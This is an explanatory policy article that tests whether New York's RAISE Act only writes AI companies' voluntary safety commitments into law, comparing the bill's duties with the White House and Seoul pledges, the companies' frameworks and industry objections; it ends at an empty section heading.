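# Does New York's RAISE Act Only Write AI Companies' Voluntary Safety Promises into Law?

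## What the sponsors said and what the companies had promised

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

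While the bill was before the legislature and then the governor, its sponsors argued that it would place little burden on the leading AI companies because they had already promised to do what it required. These voluntary commitments were public pledges that no law required a company to make or keep. Groups of companies made them to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Several companies also published their own safety frameworks, describing how they would test for severe risks and what they would do if they found them.

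Any check of the sponsors' argument has to deal with two texts. Both houses passed one in June 2025 (the June 2025 bill). In 2026 the legislature rewrote it, taking most of the new wording from SB 53, a California law of September 2025 (the result is the amended law). The sponsors made their case for the June 2025 bill. The two texts differ even in their basic terms:

| | June 2025 bill | Amended law |
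|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some smaller models "distilled" from them (trained on a larger model or its output) | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| Companies with the main duties | "Large developers", which have spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models | "Large frontier developers", which with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year |
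| Harm in question | "Critical harm": at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or damage of $1 billion or more, caused in specified ways | "Catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a specified kind |
| Name of the safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |

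### The claim in the sponsors' words

On June 12, 2025, the day the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes said in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) that many major AI companies "have voluntarily committed to create safety plans" but that no law required them to. In a statement that appears in MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025), Bores said, "Developers have promised to keep us safe," and added that the bill "simply ensures that they keep their promises."

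Bores also published a longer version of Gounardes's sentence on his official website. In it, he wrote that the law did not address whether companies have safety plans, whether those plans are reasonable, or whether anyone follows them. The word "reasonable" is an important part of that claim.

A day before the Senate vote, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) had quoted Bores on a related point. He wrote that the act "will not require many changes" from what the vast majority of AI companies were currently doing. That claim is about the companies' conduct, which can go beyond their promises or fall short of them.

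By August, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the European Union's new Code of Practice for AI. The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), argued on August 21 in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that the signatures disproved the complaint that developers could not follow such rules. The signatures are decent evidence of feasibility but weaker evidence of a voluntary promise, since companies use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. On September 29, after California's governor signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, described their own bill as doing "a simple, crucial thing," making sure that the most advanced developers have a plan.

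Bores made the most sweeping version of the claim in November, after a super PAC called Leading the Future had chosen his campaign for Congress as its first target. The group opposes state regulation of AI, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Responding on CNBC's *Squawk Box*, Bores said his opponents wanted no regulation whatsoever, whereas "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law," as TechRepublic's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2025) reported on November 25. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone*, an interview from the same month, he summarized the bill as an instruction to "design your own safety plan and stick to it."

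Bores made the bill sound bigger in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an op-ed from the same autumn. He accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft of having "failed to meet voluntary commitments" and of undercutting each other on safety to ship faster. One of the duties he listed was that companies must not release models that "their own tests find" would unreasonably risk catastrophe. The clause itself is broader, because it forbids the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk, whoever finds the risk.

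Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, also made this argument when he introduced Bores in the 2025 episode *The RAISE Act*. He called an earlier draft "very much in line with voluntary commitments" that developers had made. That draft also included outside audits and whistleblower protections.

### Where "merely codifies" comes from

The common summary of the sponsors' position, that the act merely codifies existing promises, is a critic's wording. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, attributes to the bill's supporters the view that it "merely codifies promises that leading AI firms have already made," and quotes Bores's longer statement as proof. That statement doesn't fully support the paraphrase, because Bores was asking companies to have plans, to make them reasonable, and to follow them. But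 his remark on CNBC means nearly the same as "merely codifies," so the paraphrase is fair to the claim at its simplest.

Reason Foundation is less reliable on the bill itself. It puts the threshold for critical harm at "seriously hurting 100 million people". New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) sets it at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Reason Foundation estimates fines at $5 million to $15 million per violation, but the bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. It also says companies would keep records for up to five years, when the bill required them to keep records for as long as a model was in use and for five years after that.

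It also describes an annual independent review. The New York State Senate's print of June 3 required a yearly third-party audit, but the print of June 9, which became the June 2025 bill, required only the company's own annual review of its protocol. The fines also seem to come from an older draft. Rinehart described penalties of 5 and 15 percent of computing costs, which yields the same $5 million to $15 million, although the June 3 print already had the higher caps.

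On one point the commentary is right, and it matters for the sponsors' claim: the bill nowhere defines an "unreasonable risk".

### Three claims in one

The sponsors' statements run together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The boldest claim is about the act's content, namely that it requires only what companies had already promised. "All the RAISE Act does" is a claim of this kind. Testing it means comparing each duty in the act with the promises, and one substantial duty without a counterpart would disprove it. Bores's longer statement already casts doubt on it, because a company that promises to write a safety plan has not promised that the plan will satisfy someone else's idea of what is reasonable.

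A more cautious claim is that the act lets the state take companies to court for breaking promises they have already made. "Ensures that they keep their promises" and "stick to it" both express this claim, which can be true even if the act adds a few duties of its own. It is also more consistent with the accusation in Bores's op-ed that companies were breaking their promises. Enforcement would burden companies little and change little if they were keeping every promise, but if Bores was right, even a law that only enforced the promises would change a good deal.

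The remaining claim is that the act extends promises made by some companies to every company above a certain size. Bores's op-ed explains the reasoning with an example. Company A spends six months on safety testing and loses customers to Company B, which spends three and launches first. Company A then cuts its next round of testing to three months, and later rounds to two and then one. A legal minimum, he argues, removes the reward for cutting. Bores compared this with New York's cybersecurity rules, which the state imposed on financial institutions in 2017 and extended in 2019 to any business holding New Yorkers' data. Wall Street did not move to Delaware over those rules, which he wrote "formalized what responsible companies already do."

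Of the three arguments, this is the best one for having a law at all, because it explains why even a company that keeps its promises might want one. It also differs most from the claim that the act "merely codifies" those promises, since every duty in the act is new to a developer that never signed the voluntary commitments.

### The White House commitments

The earliest joint promises date from July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

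The companies agreed to:

- test their models through red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behavior, with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
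- develop ways for people to tell when audio or images come from an AI;
- publish reports on what significant new models can do, where they fail and what they are unsuited for;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as disease and climate change.

Several of these promises have little to do with catastrophe. No company promised the White House a written safety plan or promised to hold back a model that turned out to be dangerous, though these are the promises one would most expect from the sponsors' description. The promises about particular models also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which meant more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2.

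The sponsors have some support in one line of the document, where the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. So the companies expected law to eventually replace the promises, though they did not agree to any particular law.

### The Seoul commitments

The safety plans come from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed on May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. A few others joined later, but DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models drew wide attention in early 2025, did not.

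Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments then run through what a company has to do, in eight clauses:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models across their life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, and check whether a model has crossed them.
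3. Explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for example by changing a model's behavior or securing its weights.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all of this.
6. Assign responsibility and resources inside the company for keeping the commitments.
7. Be open with the public about how it is carrying them out, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit.
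8. Explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part, if they do.

The fourth clause is the strongest promise any of these companies made jointly. A signatory may continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below its thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below them, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. The promise is broad on paper because it covers development as well as release, but the company sets the thresholds (with input from "trusted actors", including governments where appropriate), measures the risk, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company could technically keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that no model ever reached it.

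Gounardes's statement that companies had committed to create safety plans is therefore accurate for the companies that signed at Seoul, though the White House text alone would not support it.

### The companies' own frameworks

By the time the bill passed, four of the five developers below had published finished frameworks, and xAI had published a draft. The table shows each document as it stood in June 2025.

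| Company and document | Main risks | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (first version September 2023) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that can do AI research | Stronger safeguards become mandatory; if they are not ready, the company restricts the model and, if need be, pauses training |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023, revised April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | At "High" capability, safeguards must be in place before release; at "Critical", during development too |
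| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024, revised February 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; automated AI research; deceptive models | General release only after an internal body accepts the case that safeguards are adequate |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | At "high" risk, no release until the company has reduced the risk; at "critical" risk, development stops |
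| xAI, draft *Risk Management Framework* (February 2025) | Malicious use; loss of control over a model | Draft only, for future models not yet in development; the finished version came in August 2025 |

The frameworks cover many of the same risks, above all biological weapons, but differ in how firmly they bind the companies. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is close to the race that Bores described in his op-ed. Any company could also rewrite its own framework if it found it inconvenient, and in June 2025 nobody outside the company had the power to object.

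### From first draft to law

Bores began with the companies. He told Tech Brew that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and a second that December, and got edits back on both. The public history is short:

- **March 2025.** Bores's bill entered the Assembly on March 5, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27.
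- **June 2025.** The Senate bill went through new prints on June 3 and June 9 and passed the Senate on June 12, as the bill history on PolicyRisk records.
- **December 2025.** Hochul proposed replacing much of the bill with California's text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on December 11 that her version dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. She signed on December 19, and the sponsors, in New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), celebrated "a new floor for AI safety". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), what she reportedly signed was the June text, after lawmakers had agreed to approve her changes in the new year. New Yorkers call this a chapter amendment: the governor signs a bill on the understanding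 that the legislature will then alter it.
- **2026.** The legislature passed the chapter amendment (S8828/A9449), which the law firm note Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* sets out. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the act now "harmonizes directly with existing rules" in California. In June, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported, Bores lost his congressional primary to Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of the act.
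- **January 1, 2027.** The amended law takes effect as Article 44-B of the General Business Law.

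## The June 2025 bill compared with the promises

The June 2025 bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, placed eight main duties on large developers. The companies had already promised two of them and something close to four more. The remaining two were new, so Bores was wrong, at least about this text, to say that the act only put the commitments into law.

The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives in full, is the best document for the comparison. Its signatories also reaffirmed the main White House practices, such as red-teaming and sharing information, so it includes nearly everything the companies had promised jointly. In the table, "partly promised" means that the duty goes beyond a similar promise.

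| Duty in the June 2025 bill | Closest promise at Seoul | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt and publish a safety and security protocol | Publish a safety framework for severe risks | Promised |
| Review the protocol every year and publish material changes | Review internal governance continuously; publish changes of approach, with reasons | Promised |
| Show the state the protocol on request, leaving out only what federal law requires | Share more detail with "trusted actors", including home governments, "as appropriate" | Partly promised |
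| Put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment | Use safeguards that keep risks within the company's own thresholds | Partly promised |
| Make no knowingly false or materially misleading statements about the required documents | Be open with the public about how the company is keeping its commitments | Partly promised |
| Do not deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risk below the company's thresholds | Partly promised |
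| Keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | None | New |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Only a general promise to work toward sharing information | New |

### Plans, reviews and safeguards

The duty to adopt and publish a protocol matches the promises most closely. A protocol had to describe the company's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and its testing, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The Seoul signatories had promised versions of all of these. The bill added a standard of quality by requiring the protections to be "reasonable" and to "appropriately reduce" the risk if they worked.

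Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause reading by a blogger who supported the bill, illustrates the difference with the example of a company that plans to run no tests and hope for the best. The bill prescribed no particular tests, so the company could write such a plan, but the attorney general might then sue. Mowshowitz thought most affected companies already published their protocols and would only have to add the tests they intended to run.

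The bill's yearly review requirement added little to what companies had already promised, which was to review their governance continuously and to monitor whether their safeguards were adequate. A yearly deadline is easier to check than a promise of continuous review, but it isn't more demanding.

State access is a more doubtful case. The Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for OpenAI or Anthropic is the US federal government, not New York's. The text also lets the company judge what is appropriate to share. The bill would let a company remove trade secrets from the public copy of its protocol, but not from a copy requested by the attorney general or the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

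The bill covered false statements, and a promise to be open implies a promise not to make them. It also covered knowing omissions that would mislead, which the companies had not addressed.

### Test records and incident reports

No company had promised to keep its test records for a fixed period, or in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. The bill required both, but only "as and when reasonably possible", and it did not require the company to hand the records to anyone. The state had a right of access only to the protocol. The records would have mattered mainly in a lawsuit, or to investigators trying to establish after an accident what the company had known.

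Incident reporting was the clearer addition. A safety incident meant either an actual case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, leak or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model.

An event on this list counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, so a chatbot that wandered off topic would not qualify. The 72 hours began when the company learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had happened.

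An incident report needed the date, the reason the event qualified and a plain description, and Mowshowitz showed that two sentences could cover all three. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) compared the procedure to reporting data breaches. Although the paperwork was light, a company would no longer have been free to keep a serious incident to itself.

### The ban on unreasonably risky releases

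The bill's most important clause barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It looks much like the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risk stays above the company's thresholds.

The main difference is who decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, though they promised to explain their choice and give examples of intolerable situations. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider could therefore identify a company that released a model above its own threshold, but could only complain if they thought the threshold was in the wrong place. Under the bill, the attorney general could sue over the choice of threshold too, and a court would decide.

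Some descriptions of the bill obscure this difference. In TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), Bores said companies can't release a model "if their testing shows an unreasonable risk", much as he had written in his op-ed. MultiState likewise described a ban on models that "the developer determines" would create such a risk. If either description were right, the company would still judge the risk itself, and the ban would add little to the Seoul commitments except a penalty.

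The clause on false statements applies only to a company that acts "knowingly", but the ban has no such limit. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, put the ban under the heading "strict liability", the legal term for liability without fault. She also noted that SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban.

Calling the bill's standard "strict liability" overstates it, because a court must ask what a sensible company would have done before it can call a risk unreasonable. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, came closer when he wrote that the attorney general would enforce "ex ante reasonableness standards", which apply before any harm occurs. Good faith alone would not protect a company that tested carefully and missed a danger, although a court might well treat careful testing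 as evidence in its favor.

In two respects the companies had promised more than the bill required. The Seoul promise covers developing a dangerous model, while the bill left training and testing alone. (It did reach some use inside the company. "Deploy" included using a model for purposes other than developing it, evaluating models or complying with the law, although Mowshowitz read the word as meaning outside access.)

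The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also covered a wider range of cyberattacks than the bill did. Under the bill, critical harm had to come about through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model committing what would be a serious crime with "no meaningful human intervention". If a hacker directed a model step by step through an attack that caused $1 billion in damage, the attack would seem to fall outside both categories.

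### An example: passing the company's test and failing the state's

Suppose that a developer limits how much its models may help a novice plan the production of a dangerous virus. In its trials, novices with only a search engine get 20 percent of the planning steps right. The company has said that it will not release a model that raises this figure by more than 30 percentage points. Its new model raises it by 25 points, to 45 percent, and the company publishes the result and releases the model. (The numbers here and below are invented.)

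The company has kept its Seoul promise. It set a threshold, tested the model against it and stayed below.

The attorney general reads the protocol, asks for the fuller copy and concludes that 25 points is far too much for a product with millions of users. Nobody has been hurt, but the bill did not require the state to wait for an injury. Once the attorney general showed that the bill covered the company and the model, two questions would remain.

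The first question is whether the feared attack would count as critical harm. It would involve a biological weapon and could injure more than 100 people. But because a human would carry out the attack, the bill set three further conditions. The company's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced. The second condition could rule the attack out, since any particular attack is improbable.

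If the case survived that, the court would have to decide whether the risk was "unreasonable", a term the bill left undefined. It might borrow from negligence law, where judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and stronger filters would cost the company $20 million and halve the chance of an attack.

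- If the model without the filters adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, the expected damage is $100 million. The filters would prevent half of that, or $50 million, so releasing the model without them looks unreasonable.
- If the added chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $10 million. The filters would prevent $5 million and cost four times as much, so the release looks defensible.

The result would then depend on a probability that neither side could measure well. The company might answer that its threshold was no looser than its rivals', which would help but might not be enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of frontier AI, notes that American courts judge negligence by "reasonable practice" rather than merely by common practice.

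The court could fine the company, order it to withdraw the model, or find that it had been right. In each case, someone outside the company would have ruled on its threshold, and no company had agreed to that at Seoul.

Companies could already face such rulings. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that, while regulation before release remains weak, tort law will largely govern frontier AI. But a tort claim for damages normally has to wait until someone has been harmed, and the bill would have let the state act earlier.

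### Who the bill covered

The bill classed a company as a large developer based on how much it had spent on training frontier models and whether it developed, deployed or operated them at least partly in New York. The company did not need to have signed any voluntary promises. A company based in California or China could therefore fall under the bill if New Yorkers used its model. A buyer that acquired all the rights to a frontier model took on the seller's duties. The bill exempted accredited universities for academic research.

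The bill's text therefore extended the promises to companies that had made none, but in June 2025 this would have changed little. MultiState expected the bill to cover essentially OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, all of which had signed at Seoul. Mowshowitz, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch, thought that xAI's Grok 3 was probably the only existing model above 10^26 operations. Most of the non-signers that the bill would have bound were companies that might reach that scale later.

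The bill could have covered DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments and which OpenAI had accused of training a model on ChatGPT's output. The bill counted a model trained this way, called a distilled model, as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. But the bill's requirements applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company that made a single cheap copy of a powerful model would have been exempt even if the copy was dangerous.

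Some companies had signed the commitments at Seoul without following through. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI separately from the signatories with published frameworks. Under the bill, any of them that grew large enough would have had to publish a plan.

### The penalties

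For a breach of any of the eight duties, the attorney general could seek a fine based on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to comply. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue under it, but it left other laws in place.

These powers applied to the old promises as much as to the new duties. A company that failed to publish a safety framework after Seoul faced criticism, but under the bill it could have been fined for failing to publish a protocol. This strongly supports the sponsors' more cautious claim that the bill made companies keep their word.

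The fines were modest for companies of this size, and Frazier warned that a rich developer might treat $10 million as a cost of doing business. According to the New York State Senate's copy, the version Bores introduced in March 2025 had capped fines at 5 percent of a developer's computing costs for training frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. The June bill's fixed limits were lower for every company that had spent more than $200 million. A court order to withdraw a popular model could have cost a developer far more than the fines in either version.

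### What the legislature took out

The March version contained two further duties that went well beyond the promises. A large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would have assessed the company's internal controls and listed any violations, and the company would have had to publish the report with limited redactions.

The companies had promised much less. They had agreed to outside red-teaming, which tests a model rather than a company's compliance, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) described early policies in which companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

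The other duty protected whistleblowers. A company could not silence or punish employees who told it or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The protection also covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, and a company that retaliated could owe the employee up to $10,000. None of the joint commitments contained anything similar.

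Lawmakers dropped the whistleblower protection and the audits together, after the New York State Senate's June 3 print of the bill. According to MultiState, the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, while Bores's office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Frazier had also questioned whether there were enough qualified auditors.

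A smaller cut, which received less attention, removed the March version's requirement that each protocol be specific enough for the company or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The passed bill required only that the protocol enable the company or a third party to comply with the law. The bill was therefore weaker on this point than the Seoul text, which says people should be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

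Even the Assembly's own press release still described a third-party review after the bill had dropped the audit requirement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also told its readers that a qualified third party would have to review safety plans. *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* (Crouse, 2025) still listed outside audits four days after the Senate vote. Anyone who relied on these accounts would have thought the bill went further beyond the companies' promises than it did.

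## What the industry objected to and whether companies kept their promises

The June 2025 bill drew a lobbying campaign, several veto requests and millions of dollars in political spending, which is odd if it mostly repeated what the leading AI companies had promised. Part of the explanation is that many of its loudest opponents were investors and trade associations, which had made no such promises. The labs had narrower complaints, and two of them welcomed the law after the governor changed it.

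### Who fought the bill

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms, said in a memo prepared for legislators in June 2025 that the RAISE Act and other AI bills went "far beyond targeted oversight" (City & State, 2025). By October the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Google alone had shown the group's ads against the act more than 6 million times.

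*AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* listed the network's partners as Andreessen Horowitz, Anyscale, Exowatt, Scale AI, Sourcegraph and Y Combinator. Only Scale AI had signed the White House commitments, and none of the six had signed at Seoul.

The trade associations are harder to classify, because a trade group's letter is weak evidence of what any one member thinks. Tech:NYC, which urged Governor Hochul to veto the bill, represents Google and Meta, according to the National Law Review, and both companies had signed both sets of commitments.

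Bores told Transformer that some recipients of his early drafts gave "very substantive engagement". He said others, naming "venture capital groups in California", gave no feedback and later were among the loudest groups spending money against the bill.

The super PAC Leading the Future spent far more. It had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, and it spent about $8 million opposing Bores, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). In December, it ran ads saying the act would "crush jobs", according to Axios. A later $1 million ad instead attacked his past work at the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). A rival group, Public First Action, backed Bores. Anthropic had given that group $20 million, which could be spent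 only on educating the public about AI policy.

Bores's defeat in June 2026 is weak evidence of how voters saw the act, since the winner had co-sponsored it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC attacked him and finished within a few thousand votes of winning.

### Unclear definitions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed his concerns about the bill on X after it passed. He called it "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions", a criticism Reason Foundation later quoted. He thought the definition of a safety incident was so loose, and the 72-hour deadline so short, that companies would report trivial events. He also worried that the state could sue over a flawed safety plan before the company had a chance to fix it, and that minor violations could bring multimillion-dollar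 fines. He said this made the bill "a real risk to smaller companies", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

Bores replied to him that the bill would cover only companies spending over $100 million on computing, and that courts usually save the largest fines for severe violations. He said New York's financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that the first report could be short. He also argued that guaranteeing companies a chance to fix violations would leave the attorney general "effectively toothless".

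Bores was mostly right about company size, but the bill could still cover a small company. It set its threshold based on spending rather than revenue, so a company with no revenue could qualify. Transformer cited Safe Superintelligence, the startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as an example.

Clark's objection could be right even if the bill contained only old promises. A company can tolerate a vague promise because it decides what the promise means. If the same words become law, their vagueness becomes a legal risk because a prosecutor and a judge interpret them.

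### The attorney general's discretion

Reason Foundation objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" over what counted as an unreasonable risk, with no metrics or probability thresholds. This overstates the power, because the attorney general could only bring a case and a court would decide it. But the foundation was right that the legislature had left the hardest question, which risks are unreasonable, to others.

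Bores partly answered this objection in his op-ed, noting that New York already requires companies that handle consumer data to take "reasonable" security measures and that the attorney general has successfully sued companies that did not. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", which he called a common issue for many laws. The data security law is similar in form, but the comparison works less well in practice because courts have fewer established practices to go by when deciding what a careful AI developer would do.

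This objection contradicts the sponsors' claim more directly than any other, because no company had agreed to let a state official challenge its thresholds. If that discretion was a real burden, the bill did more than write companies' promises into law.

### Blame for other people's misuse

Several trade groups complained that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) wrote for the trade association NetChoice that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. Nine signers, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, had made a similar comparison in an earlier letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) predicted that the liability would force many open projects to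 close or leave the state.

These complaints are hard to reconcile with what the labs had promised. The companies that signed the White House commitments had agreed to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks, most of which arise when somebody misuses a model. A company that agreed to study how someone might use its model to build a weapon can hardly argue that such misuse is impossible to anticipate, though it can fairly object to being fined if it anticipates wrongly. The bill also required less than Hedger suggested, since it covered only severe harms that were reasonably foreseeable and that better precautions could have prevented or reduced.

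The problem is harder for open models, which anyone can download and alter. The AI Alliance (2025), writing for open-source developers, called the duties "unworkable" because developers lose control of open models after releasing them. It predicted that the duties would effectively ban large open models in New York. That may be true, but Meta and Mistral, which both release open models, had promised at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within their thresholds.

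The American Innovators Network made almost the opposite objection in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, arguing that many developers already follow safety protocols and that the act "duplicates existing safeguards" while adding bureaucracy. This concedes part of the sponsors' case. The same duty cannot be both unworkable and already standard practice, though some of the bill's duties could be unworkable and others standard.

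Hedger also objected on free-speech grounds. He cited a 2024 federal appeals court ruling in NetChoice's favor, which held that a California law compelled speech by making businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. This objection does not depend on what companies promised, so a company that willingly publishes a safety plan may still have a constitutional complaint if a state requires it to publish one.

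### A patchwork of laws, and China

Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Leading the Future called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership. The two parts of the group's argument bear differently on the sponsors' claim.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws could be true even if every legal duty repeated a voluntary promise. If fifty states each copied the Seoul commitments with different deadlines and definitions, companies would face fifty sets of paperwork. Bores and Gounardes agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that one was coming. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag". In their September statement, he and Bores also argued that California and New York could together create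 a de facto national standard.

The warning about China is harder to reconcile with the claim that the act only writes voluntary promises into law. The warning makes sense only if the law would slow American companies down, and a law that required only what they were already doing would barely slow them.

### Innovation and companies leaving

On May 29, 2025, about thirty investors wrote to legislative leaders that the bill would drive talent and capital out of New York. Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) printed the letter, whose signers included partners at Union Square Ventures, Index Ventures and SV Angel. Their most specific complaint was that yearly outside audits would give "an emerging and unproven auditing industry" power over product development. The coalition letter had also objected to the audits. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement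 eleven days after the investors wrote, so neither letter reliably describes the burdens of the bill that passed.

Other critics kept warning about startups after the audits were dropped. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill an "eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, as Transformer reported. Samuels (2025), in *Tech:NYC’s Statement After the Conclusion of the 2025 New York Legislative Session*, predicted heavy compliance costs, "especially" for smaller companies. The American Innovators Network argued that "every startup will eventually be covered" because the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's whole life. The threshold was cumulative, but it counted only spending on training frontier models, so a startup that built a medical app on OpenAI's model would get no closer to it, however long it operated.

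ASIS International's *New York’s RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers* reported critics' concern that a startup could still suffer indirectly if a developer withheld a model from the state. A developer could have escaped the bill only by giving up its New York customers, so moving its headquarters to New Jersey would not have helped. Bores replied to such warnings that banks had stayed when the state regulated their cybersecurity.

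### Support for the signed law

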